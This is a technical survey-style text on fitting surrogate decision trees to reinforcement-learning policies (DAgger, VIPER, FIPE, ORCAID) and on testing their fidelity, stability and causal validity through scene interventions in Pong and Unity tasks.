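Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to give a learner practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. For a surrogate tree it works like this:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action the network would have chosen there.
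4. Add them to the earlier data, fit a new tree to everything, and return to step 2.

In Pong, a good network keeps its paddle close to the ball's path, so recordings of its play may contain hardly any frames with the paddle at the wrong end of the screen. An imperfect tree soon moves the paddle there. The network then labels those frames, and the next tree can learn from them how to bring the paddle back. After a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the tree that does best in validation.

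This suits visual policies well. The emulator draws an image for every state the tree reaches, so each state provides both the image the network needs and the features the tree needs.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies does almost as well on the states it visits as the best available policy does on the states pooled from all rounds. The proof requires the learner's loss to be strongly convex, so it doesn't cover decision trees. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and use CART in the loop as a heuristic. The heuristic may work very well, but only a closed-loop test can show whether it has worked for a particular tree.

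### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) illustrates the problem with a learner that drives near the edge of a cliff. VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it resamples the data, drawing each state with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the value of the action the network chooses, so for a DQN, w(s) is the difference in value between the best and worst actions.

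For networks without Q-values, such as the Unity agents and others trained with PPO, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. The weight then reflects how much more probable the network makes one action than the others, which may differ from how much the choice affects the outcome.

An invented example with three Pong states shows the effect. The tree can use only one test, on the distance between the ball and the player's paddle.

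| Ball | Frames out of 100 | Network's move | Best value | Worst value | Gap | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 60 | stay | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Halfway | 30 | up | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Close | 10 | down | 0.95 | −0.10 | 1.05 | 70% |

Without weights, a threshold between "far" and "halfway" leaves a Gini impurity of 0.15, and one between "halfway" and "close" leaves 0.40, so CART chooses the first. The resulting tree keeps the paddle still when the ball is far away and moves it up otherwise. It matches the network on 90 frames but is wrong whenever the ball is close.

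After resampling, the same two thresholds leave impurities of 0.175 and 0.133, so CART selects the second. The new tree moves the paddle down when the ball is close and otherwise keeps it still. Its agreement on the original frames falls to 70 per cent, but each of its errors now causes a loss of at most 0.05 instead of up to 1.05.

With a second test, the tree could match the network in all three states, and the weights would make no difference. The weights matter when the tree is too small, or its features too poor, to match the network everywhere. This fits the results on Pong, where unweighted DAgger also reached a return of 21 but needed 7,967 nodes, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a return of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed 127. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states.

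The weight can also be too high. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, even though confusing the two good actions does no harm.

### A replacement or an explanation?

In the example, the weighted tree would play better, but the unweighted tree correctly predicts the network's actions more often. Bastani and colleagues prove that this conflict can be almost total. In their construction, an agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward lies just below the row near the left end, so the optimal policy is to move left and then step down to it. The right end has a slightly smaller reward.

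If it takes 30 moves to walk off either end, the largest reward is 90. A policy that always goes left agrees with the optimal one on 29 of its 30 moves, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees on only one move and earns more than 89. These rates are already calculated over the states each policy visits, so measuring agreement in closed loop would still favor the policy that earns nothing.

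The policy that goes right is an excellent replacement for the optimal policy but useless as an explanation of it, because it gets the direction wrong. The policy that goes left matches the optimal policy's behaviour closely, but it leaves out the one step that earns the reward.

Judging a tree by its return is most justified when the tree will replace the network. The tree's rules are then the policy, so it no longer matters whether the network would have acted the same way. Return is also somewhat useful for judging a tree meant as an explanation, because it penalises only the disagreements with the network that have consequences.

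Agreement matters more if the network stays in use. A tree that plays well but differently, like the RoadRunner tree that matched its DQN on barely half of its decisions, is little help in predicting the network's next move. A tree that plays better than the network can even hide the network's faults. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that performance alone does not show how far a simpler controller matches or explains a network.

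Bastani and colleagues used a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent and the state consists of five numbers instead of an image. The original network and a tree with 31 nodes both achieved the maximum of 250 steps in test runs. They then used a solver to search for starting positions from which the tree would lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so the two policies behaved differently despite their equal scores.

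Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in that region, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is an impressive result for a tree meant to replace the network. But they chose the new rule because it was safe, not because the network follows it, and the proof covers only the tree. They say they can't know whether the network has other faults.

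Agreement with the network should be the main test of a tree used as an explanation, but a closed-loop run is still useful. While the tree plays, the experimenter can compute the network's action at every step and so measure agreement on the states the tree reaches as well as on those the network reaches. If agreement is much lower on the tree's states, the rules probably describe the network only in the states it usually reaches. The run may also reveal a rare disagreement that loses the game, which a high average would hide.

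A good return also shows that the tree's features are sufficient for the task, but not that the network uses them. The Pong tree shows that a player can beat this opponent using only the ball and its own paddle, but the DQN received the whole screen as input and may have relied on something else.

Differences in return can also cancel out in the average, for example if the tree does better than the network from some starting positions and worse from others. Dahlin and colleagues therefore started both controllers from the same positions and compared their returns from each position. They used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. As the depth of ordinary trees increased from 2 to 9, they chose the network's action steadily more often over a grid of 10,000 states, but the gap between their returns and the network's grew slightly.

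### Three later studies

Since VIPER, other researchers have varied how they collect the training states and how they judge the trees. The three studies below fit trees or rules to networks that receive numerical states, so none tests a visual policy.

Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, compared three sources of training states on seven control tasks:

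- recordings of the network's own episodes;
- random points from a box around the states the network had visited;
- an iterative method much like DAgger, in which the best tree so far supplies new states and the network labels them.

Each method had 30,000 samples, and the trees had depths from 1 to 10. Most were oblique trees, which test a weighted sum of several variables at each node.

The iterative method was the only one to solve all seven tasks. Recordings of the network alone left gaps. In the pendulum task, for instance, a good agent quickly swings the pendulum upright and holds it there, so the recordings contain few other states. Part of the iterative method's success came from the oblique tests. With ordinary CART trees, it failed on two tasks at every depth tested, including the lunar-landing task, which an oblique tree solved at depth 2. That tree has only three tests, but each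 can combine eight variables, and Engelhardt and colleagues concede that such combinations are hard to interpret.

The paper judged the trees by return. The iterative trees matched or exceeded the network's return in six of the seven tasks, which the paper presents as an advantage.

Their comparison also shows that the choice of states to sample depends on what the tree is for. In Mountain Car, the random points covered regions that the network never visits, where its actions were needlessly complicated, and shallow trees that learned these actions performed poorly. Engelhardt and colleagues call some of the actions "wrong", which makes sense if the tree is meant to replace the network. But they are still part of the network's policy, and someone who wants to know what it would do in an unusual state may need them.

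In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise VIPER for favouring reward over fidelity. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the tree's choices differ from the network's. The criticism is fair for small trees. A tree that matched the network everywhere would also have zero loss under VIPER, so VIPER's preference for reward matters only when the tree cannot match the network perfectly.

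FIPE was tested on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the inputs are quantities such as a unit's health and its distance from the enemy. With three marines on each side, FIPE's trees agreed with the network on 89.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 71.7 per cent for DAgger and 66.0 per cent for VIPER. FIPE's trees also won more often.

With eight marines on each side, agreement revealed almost nothing about the chances of winning:

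| Method and model | Agreement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER, tree | 0.765 | 0.007 |
| DAgger, tree | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| FIPE, tree | 0.791 | 0.240 |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 0.774 | 0.643 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 0.769 | 0.788 |

The last two rows use models other than trees. The support vector machine won more than three quarters of its battles and VIPER's tree won fewer than one in a hundred, although their agreement differed by less than half a percentage point. FIPE's evaluation also includes a combined score that averages agreement and rescaled reward. That score would hide this difference, so it is more useful to look at agreement and reward separately.

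Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, measure fidelity and performance separately. Their method extracts rules from networks with continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, where it is unrealistic to expect an exact match. They measure fidelity by the error between the two actions, for example the mean squared error, and performance by the rules' return divided by the network's. They want this ratio to be close to 1, which is the right target for an explanation, since a ratio well above 1 also means that the rules behave differently from the network. The ratio is easy to misread when returns are negative. If the network scores −170 and the rules score −340, the ratio is 2 although the rules did worse. On nine control tasks, they report better fidelity and smaller models than earlier methods, with rules that could still solve the tasks.

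ORCAID combines a DAgger loop with artificial states. It groups the recorded states into clusters, adds random noise to the cluster centres and records the network's action at each resulting point. The rules are therefore also trained on some states just outside those the network usually visits. With a visual policy, this method would require rendering an image for every artificial state first, as would Engelhardt and colleagues' random points.

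## When several trees fit the same network

In the Unity task, the gold cylinder always rotates on top of the blue platform, so an agent that faces one usually faces the other. Hachaj and Piekarczyk don't report how strongly the two objects' areas in the image are correlated. Suppose the platform fills exactly ten times as much of the Center region as the cylinder in every recorded frame. The tests "Center_Platform is at least 0.3" and "Center_Collectible is at least 0.03" then divide the frames in the same way, so they have the same Gini gain and CART has no basis for choosing between them.

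A reader of the first tree would conclude that the agent moves forward because there is a platform ahead, while a reader of the second would think it was going after the cylinder. As with the platform and its shadow, no fidelity score can show which reader is right, even on held-out episodes. A closed-loop test doesn't help either, since the cylinder stays on the platform no matter what controls the agent. Scikit-learn examines features in random order, so the random seed may determine which explanation the reader sees.

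Other ties come from the features. The four shares in a region add up to 1, and the South region, just in front of the agent's feet, will often contain only ground and platform. In those frames, "South_Platform is at least 0.4" is the same test as "South_Ground is at most 0.6". The first could be read as saying that the agent jumps because the platform is near, and the second that it jumps because it is running out of ground. The printed jumping rule includes both features.

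The odd upper limit on the cylinder in the printed forward rule may have a similar origin. If the cylinder and the platform grow together in the image as the agent approaches, an upper limit on the platform's share might have worked nearly as well.

Even a near-tie between two tests is enough to make a tree unreliable. Suppose there are 1,000 frames, half "forward" and half "stop". The best threshold on the platform puts 20 frames on the wrong side, ten of each kind, and the best threshold on the cylinder puts 22 there, 11 of each kind. CART chooses the platform because its weighted impurity is 0.039, against 0.043 for the cylinder. If we remove one episode of 100 frames, again half and half, that contains two of the platform's errors and six of the cylinder's, the platform has 18 errors left and the cylinder has 16, so CART chooses the cylinder instead. The groups below the first test then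 contain different frames, and the later tests may change as well. The cross-validation score, which estimates how well trees of this kind match the network on average, would hardly change.

### A hundred trees for one model

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. They used eight tabular datasets, such as medical records and wine measurements. For each one they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many trees, and treated it as the black box. They then fitted a readable tree to the same forest 100 times, changing only the artificial examples used to query it.

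They made these examples by adding random noise to real ones, then ran the forest on them to get its predictions. In the standard version, they gave each tree a fixed number of examples, nine times as many as the original training data contained.

Their own version decides at each node how many examples it needs. It compares the best split so far with its rivals and estimates the probability p that a fresh sample would favour a rival. If p is above an accepted level α, it requests more examples. For a single rival, the number needed is about

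n′ = n · (z(α) / z(p))²,

where n is the number used so far and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, a p of 0.3 means that about 60,000 examples are needed. If p is 0.45, because the two splits are almost equally good, the figure is over a million. When there are several rivals, the method adds up their probabilities. It stops at 500,000 examples per node and then takes whichever split is ahead.

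The table shows how many different trees each version produced in 100 attempts. All trees had six layers, including the root.

| Data | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
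| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With fixed samples, nearly every attempt gave a different tree, even though the samples contained between 3,150 and about 28,000 examples. The Unity trees were fitted to 1,000 frames, many of them nearly identical. A slightly different threshold in the bottom layer counts as a new tree, just as a different root does. The two versions agreed with the forest about equally often, so agreement alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

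Whether this instability matters depends on the tree's purpose. Zhou and colleagues accept a structure that is partly due to chance if the tree replaces the model, because the tree then makes the predictions itself. A tree meant to reveal something about the original model should come out the same each time the procedure is repeated. The 2024 journal version, *Approximation trees*, concludes that common ways of fitting such trees do not achieve this.

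### New labels need new scenes

A trained visual policy can label any number of inputs, but they must be images, so the same remedy can't be applied by adding noise to the region features. Adding noise to the pixels does produce an image the network can label, but it leaves the platform in the same place, so the tree learns nothing about new situations.

The noise has to be added to the simulator's variables, such as the agent's position and heading, so that the simulator can supply both the image and the segmentation for each new scene. A full tree of depth 4 has 15 tests, so at 500,000 scenes per test it would take up to 7.5 million scenes. At 1,000 scenes per second, the simulator would need about two hours. This is feasible for a small Unity scene, but not for a robot whose scenes somebody has to arrange by hand.

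Deeper nodes could require generating more scenes, because few random scenes reach them. Zhou and colleagues waste fewer samples by adding noise only to examples that reached the node and checking that the new ones still reach it. The same method would work with saved simulator states.

The experimenter also has to decide how far to move things, since large shifts add positions the agent may never reach.

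No number of scenes can break an exact tie between two features. If the cylinder is on the platform in every scene, half a million scenes are no better than 1,000 for deciding which object the network responds to. A reproducible tree can also be wrong. If the platform's share separates the actions slightly better than the cylinder's, trees fitted to large enough samples will use the platform's share every time, even if the network responds only to the cylinder.

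### Leaving out one episode

A much easier check requires no new scenes. With a recording of 20 episodes, for example, blocked validation already fits 20 trees, each leaving out one episode. The only remaining step is to note the feature and threshold at the root of each tree.

Suppose that 13 of the trees start with South_Platform, with thresholds between 0.18 and 0.22, six start with South_Ground, and one starts with Center_Collectible. The first two features may amount to the same test, which can be checked by counting the frames they sort differently. If there are hardly any, the trees can be summarized by saying that the agent's action depends on how much of the region in front of its feet is platform and how much is ground. The tree that starts with Center_Collectible shows that one episode was enough to change the explanation, so that episode is worth examining.

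Thresholds need the same care, because a shift from 0.20 to 0.25 is harmless if no frame has a value in between but matters if 100 frames do. It is therefore better to report how many frames switch branches than how far the threshold moves.

Any two of these trees share 18 of the 20 episodes, so an unchanged root is only mild reassurance, though a changed one is a clear warning. Fitting one tree to each half of the episodes would be a harder test. It also helps to report the best gain at the root for every other feature, which CART computes anyway, so that readers can see whether another feature was almost as good and which one it was.

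Counting root features in the leave-one-out trees for the Unity agents would reveal little, since each of those trees lacks only a single frame.

The lower tests are likely to change more often than the root. Zhou and colleagues observe that a tree's structure varies most near the bottom, which is also where people look for the reason behind a particular decision. This is another reason to limit the tree's depth, besides readability.

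### Matching on familiar data, parting on new data

Trees that agree on everything in the recording can still disagree in situations it doesn't include. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem with simplified versions of small Transformers, the type of network behind language models. They did not study reinforcement-learning policies or use trees as the simplified versions.

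The main task was to complete sequences of nested brackets. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences had at most ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. It was nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75 per cent correct on more deeply nested sequences than those in training.

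Friedman and colleagues then simplified the network's second attention layer. For each position in a sequence, this layer calculates how much weight to give each earlier position by comparing lists of 32 numbers. One simplification compressed these lists, keeping only the directions in which they varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Another left the lists alone and gave all the weight to the highest-scoring position. They compared each simplified network's predictions with the original's.

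With only four of the 32 dimensions, the compressed network made the same predictions as the original almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. The version that used only the highest-scoring position also matched the original on familiar data, and it remained faithful on new arrangements. On deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, so a reader relying on it would overestimate the network. A version compressed to eight dimensions would lead a reader to underestimate the network on deeper nesting, because it failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels that the original got right.

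The second experiment used larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention component at a time and counted how often the simplified network matched the original's correct predictions. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. The largest gap was on words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that real code offers other clues to the right bracket, so the loss of one component matters less.

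They consider two explanations for the gaps. The data used for the simplification may not have included the relevant cases, or the simplification may have discarded features that are weak in familiar data but important in new situations. Both could affect a surrogate tree. If an agent's recordings contain only one frame in which a platform has no cylinder, a test for that case won't improve the tree much, and a depth limit will probably exclude it. This is an argument by analogy, and we can't infer the size of the effect for an agent from its size in bracket sequences. Still, it suggests testing the tree on new levels as well as on new episodes of the old one.

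### Is an imperfect explanation wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates in principle. She argues that a surrogate can't match the original model everywhere, because then the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent. If we can't tell which cases those are, we can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

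This is strongest when the reader has only the tree and wants to know what the agent would do in a future situation. It is weaker for a decision the agent has already made, because the software can compare the tree's action with the network's in that frame. If they differ, the tree does not explain the decision, and the software can flag the mismatch. If they match, the tree's action is right, though its reason for that action may still be wrong.

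Rudin considers the wrong reason the more serious problem, and she seems right. A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still mislead its readers. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history can appear to use race. Rudin thinks this may well be what happened. The same problem arises with the platform and the cylinder, though much less is at stake.

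Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using models that people can understand directly wherever the stakes are high. For an agent, that would mean training a tree as the policy. The camera image would still have to be turned into objects, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision.

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) is more optimistic, arguing that a simple model reflects the statistical properties of the complex one, which may be a control policy, as long as the approximation is good. This is reasonable for properties of the output, such as how often the agent jumps when the platform is near, but not for determining which of two inseparable objects makes the agent jump.

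*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) comes closer to a workable compromise. It accepts that all such approximations are wrong somewhere but argues that they can still be very useful to people who know where they fail. Experts can use them to predict reliably within a limited domain and to ask what would happen if the input were different. The same approximation can mislead a lay reader who takes it as an account of how the model works.

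For a surrogate tree, the domain would include the game or level, the range of starting positions and whether the network or the tree was in control. The label should list errors by action, with examples of frames where the tree and network differ. A label such as "97 per cent accurate" gives neither the domain nor the errors by action. It should also include the features that could replace one another without changing the score, because even a complete list of errors covers only the actions.

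### Measuring readability without readers

A tree has to be readable to be worth this trouble, but experiments with human readers are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues (2025) instead estimated readability from a program's size and the time it took to choose one action. They fitted ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear rules and small neural networks to the behaviour of trained agents, then translated each result into a simple Python program and measured it. They report that these measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people.

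Trees were more readable than small neural networks when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The measures can disagree because a tree follows only one path per decision, however many other branches it has. Running time therefore better reflects the effort of checking a single decision. Size better reflects the effort of understanding the whole policy, so a global surrogate should be judged mainly by size.

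Kohler and colleagues found that the trade-off between readability and reward depended on the task. In a lunar-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complicated policies failed to reach the target score. The number of input variables mattered a great deal. Fairly readable programs could solve Pong with 20 variables and a running task with 17, but nothing they tried solved the Atari game Seaquest with 180. In a model that predicted readability from properties of the task, the number of variables accounted for 81 per cent of the total importance when they measured readability by running time, and 36 per cent when they measured it by size.

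The Unity trees have at most 36 features, which is much closer to Pong than to Seaquest. But Kohler and colleagues selected their programs by reward, so their results are about replacing an agent rather than explaining one.

Like a count of nodes, neither measure depends on what the variables mean, so the platform tree and the cylinder tree would score the same on readability as well as fidelity.

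## Pong agents and the opponent's paddle: testing a tree by changing the scene

In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost as hard to separate as the platform and the cylinder. The game's program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the two are nearly always at the same height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that needs to know the ball's height can watch either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and we can hardly tell which from its score in the ordinary game.

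### How a tree exposed the problem

Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second applies fixed functions to this list to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. In the third, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units selects an action. The researchers trained this network with PPO and then converted it into a decision tree, much as VIPER does with a DQN. They took the object descriptions from an existing library, OCAtari, so the experiment did not test how well an agent could find the objects itself.

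Delfosse and colleagues print the path through the tree for one Pong frame. It tests the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, although one would expect it to test the distance to the ball. They conclude that the agent is ignoring the ball, at least to some extent. They find that this works because of how the opponent moves, and suggest that the opponent may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, which flickers on an Atari screen.

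The relational features made this easy to see, because a single test compares the two paddles.

But the tree describes an object-based policy. The tree and the network it explains take the same list of numbers as input, so the tree isn't direct evidence about a convolutional network that receives the screen's pixels. The evidence for pixel-based agents comes from changing the game.

### Hiding the opponent

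Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it go on playing. The ball and the agent's own paddle looked the same as before, so a player who watches the ball would lose nothing. They tested agents that had trained only on the ordinary game, where the SCoBots scored 17.2 on average and pixel-based PPO agents 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, and so did a pixel-based DQN. (The paper shows the drop in a chart, without exact scores.)

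The fault was easy to repair in the SCoBots. New agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Agents trained with an additional reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

Heat maps would not have revealed the problem. For the pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to play Pong sensibly. The maps may be accurate, since the agent may respond to all three objects, but they don't show what it uses each one for.

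The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their Pong DQN has no feature for the opponent's paddle, so hiding the opponent would not change the tree's inputs. If their DQN relied on the opponent as heavily as the agents here did, its score would collapse while the tree kept winning. They did not run this test, so we don't know whether their DQN relied on the opponent in this way.

### An opponent that stands still

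A pixel-based agent has never trained on a screen with only one paddle, so it might fail on one simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a version of Pong that keeps both paddles visible. The opponent moves normally when the ball is coming towards it but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, so during that time its paddle's height no longer shows where the ball is going. They cannot edit the Atari games' proprietary code, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs.

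The table gives the scores of six pixel-based agents, all trained on the ordinary game. Each figure is the mean of the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusual games. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is a method for training on many copies of a game in parallel.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
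| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents go from winning to losing heavily. This is much better evidence than the result with the invisible opponent, because every object is still on the screen and looks the same as before. The exception is IMPALA, whose confidence intervals for the two versions overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10), so it may not have done any worse. Pixel-based agents can evidently learn Pong without depending much on the opponent, so someone reading a tree can't assume that a particular network has this fault without testing it.

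It is unclear why IMPALA does better. Blüml and colleagues mention its more complex network and its training method as possible reasons. The main text says that the other agents all used the standard "Nature" network, but the appendix lists an IMPALA-type encoder for PPO. If the appendix is right, the encoder alone doesn't explain IMPALA's better result.

### Easier games, lower scores

Pong is one of 17 games in the study, which covers 32 variations. Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier or to change only its appearance. Blüml and colleagues chose such changes because people would also do worse in a harder game, so a lower score there proves little.

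They checked whether the variations were harder by testing human players on 15 games, with one variation of each. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. People did better on the variation in 13 games, including Pong, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms Pac-Man. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The argument depends only on the variations not being harder, which seems safe to assume for most of the games.

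The agents' scores often collapsed. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars stood still, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and i-DQN's from 33 to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The SCoBots with decision trees held up better, losing less than 30 per cent in nine games. But most gameplay changes still hurt the object-based agents considerably, so readable features evidently don't ensure that an agent has learned a sensible rule.

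Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, because the change removes one piece of information that the agents were suspected of using. The score drops in other games are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys and coconuts are removed. But punching monkeys earns points, and Delfosse and colleagues had already noticed that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. The variation therefore removes the agent's source of points as well as the danger. In Boxing, colouring the player red reduces DQN's score from 92 to −2, which shows that the network depends on colour but doesn't show how it decides when to punch.

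Even in Pong, a score is only indirect evidence of the rule an agent follows. If an agent tries to stay level with the opponent, its paddle should stop near the height where the opponent's paddle stopped. Both papers report scores, not individual moves, so we don't know how often this happened.

### What happens to saliency when the game changes

Before these studies, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered Atari games to test explanations based on saliency maps, the heat maps that highlight influential parts of an image. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that relied on such maps. Forty proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

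Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object.

The first explanation was that a Breakout agent aims at "tunnels", the gaps through which the ball can get behind the wall of bricks. The map was bright around the tunnel, as expected. But when the experimenters moved the bricks sideways, the brightness weakened if the tunnel moved left and grew if it moved right. If the map marked tunnels as such, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel.

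In Amidar, the saliency maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen, which suggested that the agent was using the score to tell where it was in the game. The experimenters changed only this display, for instance by freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent's rewards changed by different amounts depending on the alteration, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same as in the ordinary game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27.

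The third explanation was that enemies become more salient as they approach. This relationship was weak or absent in 1,000 recorded frames, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had practically no effect on their salience, although the explanation had looked right to people watching the game.

These experiments involved two games and three saliency methods, none of them Grad-CAM, so their results do not transfer directly to the Unity trees. But they suggest two ways a feature weighted by a heat map can mislead. First, an object's weight may depend on its location as well as its identity, as it did for the tunnel, so a high value of South_Platform could partly reflect where the platform is. Second, the weight may stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes, as it did for the Amidar score. A tree would then have the same inputs for two situations that the network treats differently.

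Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behavior, not to explain it. Grad-CAM can therefore suggest which split of a surrogate tree to investigate, but if it highlights a platform, that is not evidence that the platform makes the agent jump.

### Testing one split

An intervention test applies the same idea to a single rule. The experimenter changes something in the scene and checks whether the network's action changes as the tree predicts. For one split of a tree it could work like this:

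1. Choose a split and save simulator states from episodes that were not used to fit the tree. Keep those in which the tree and the network choose the same action.
2. In each state, change the scene so that the chosen feature crosses its threshold and the other features change as little as possible.
3. Render the new image and compute all the features again.
4. Record the tree's action for the new features and the network's action for the new image.
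5. Among the cases where the tree predicts a different action from before, count how often the network makes the predicted change.

With s for the original state and s′ for the altered one, the result is the share

C = P( π(s′) = T(φ(s′)) | T(φ(s′)) ≠ T(φ(s)), π(s) = T(φ(s)) ).

The condition after the bar excludes the many alterations that change neither the tree's action nor the network's. Including them would raise the agreement without testing the rule.

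According to the printed rule, the Unity agent jumps when the platform fills enough of the South region, just in front of its feet. A better way to test this than moving the agent closer to the platform is to leave the agent and the cylinder where they are and extend the platform's front edge towards the agent, or pull it back. Moving the agent would also make the cylinder look larger. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a "fat-hand" intervention because it unintentionally alters other things that may matter.

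Even this changes the ground's share along with the platform's, so the experiment tests the two together. To separate them, one could replace the same strip of ground with a different object, although such a scene may never have appeared during the network's training.

The tree should use the naive features, which only count pixels. Hachaj and Piekarczyk print trees that use Grad-CAM features, but those depend on how the network responds to the altered image, so the experimenter couldn't set their values directly. This would be true even if the Grad-CAM map were computed for a fixed action to prevent label leakage.

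In a made-up example, the experimenter alters 400 scenes on which the tree and the network had agreed. Some alterations move the platform's share across the threshold, and others are too small to do so.

| Tree's prediction | Scenes | Network does as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to jump | 60 | 48 |
| Stops jumping | 40 | 10 |
| Same action as before | 300 | 291 |

The tree and the network agree in 349 of the 400 scenes, or 87 per cent, but when the tree predicts a change in action, the network makes that change in only 58 of 100 cases. Moving the platform closer makes the network jump in 80 per cent of cases, but moving it away stops the jump in only 25 per cent. In these scenes, a close platform is therefore usually enough to trigger a jump, but something else can sustain the jump when the platform is farther away.

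The cylinder is an obvious candidate. The experimenter could take the 30 scenes in which the network still jumped after the platform moved back, and move the cylinder towards the far end of the platform so that it looks smaller. The published account of the jumping rule includes only the platform, ground and sky, so the tree should predict no change unless the move also alters those features. If the network then stopped jumping in 25 of the 30 scenes, the cylinder would be the likely reason, and the published rule would be incomplete.

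The last row of the table is a control. The network changed its action in only nine of these 300 scenes, so it doesn't react to every small alteration. If it had changed its action in 100, its 48 new jumps would mean much less. But small alterations are only a partial control. A better test would also include alterations that affect something the tree ignores but are as large as those in the other rows.

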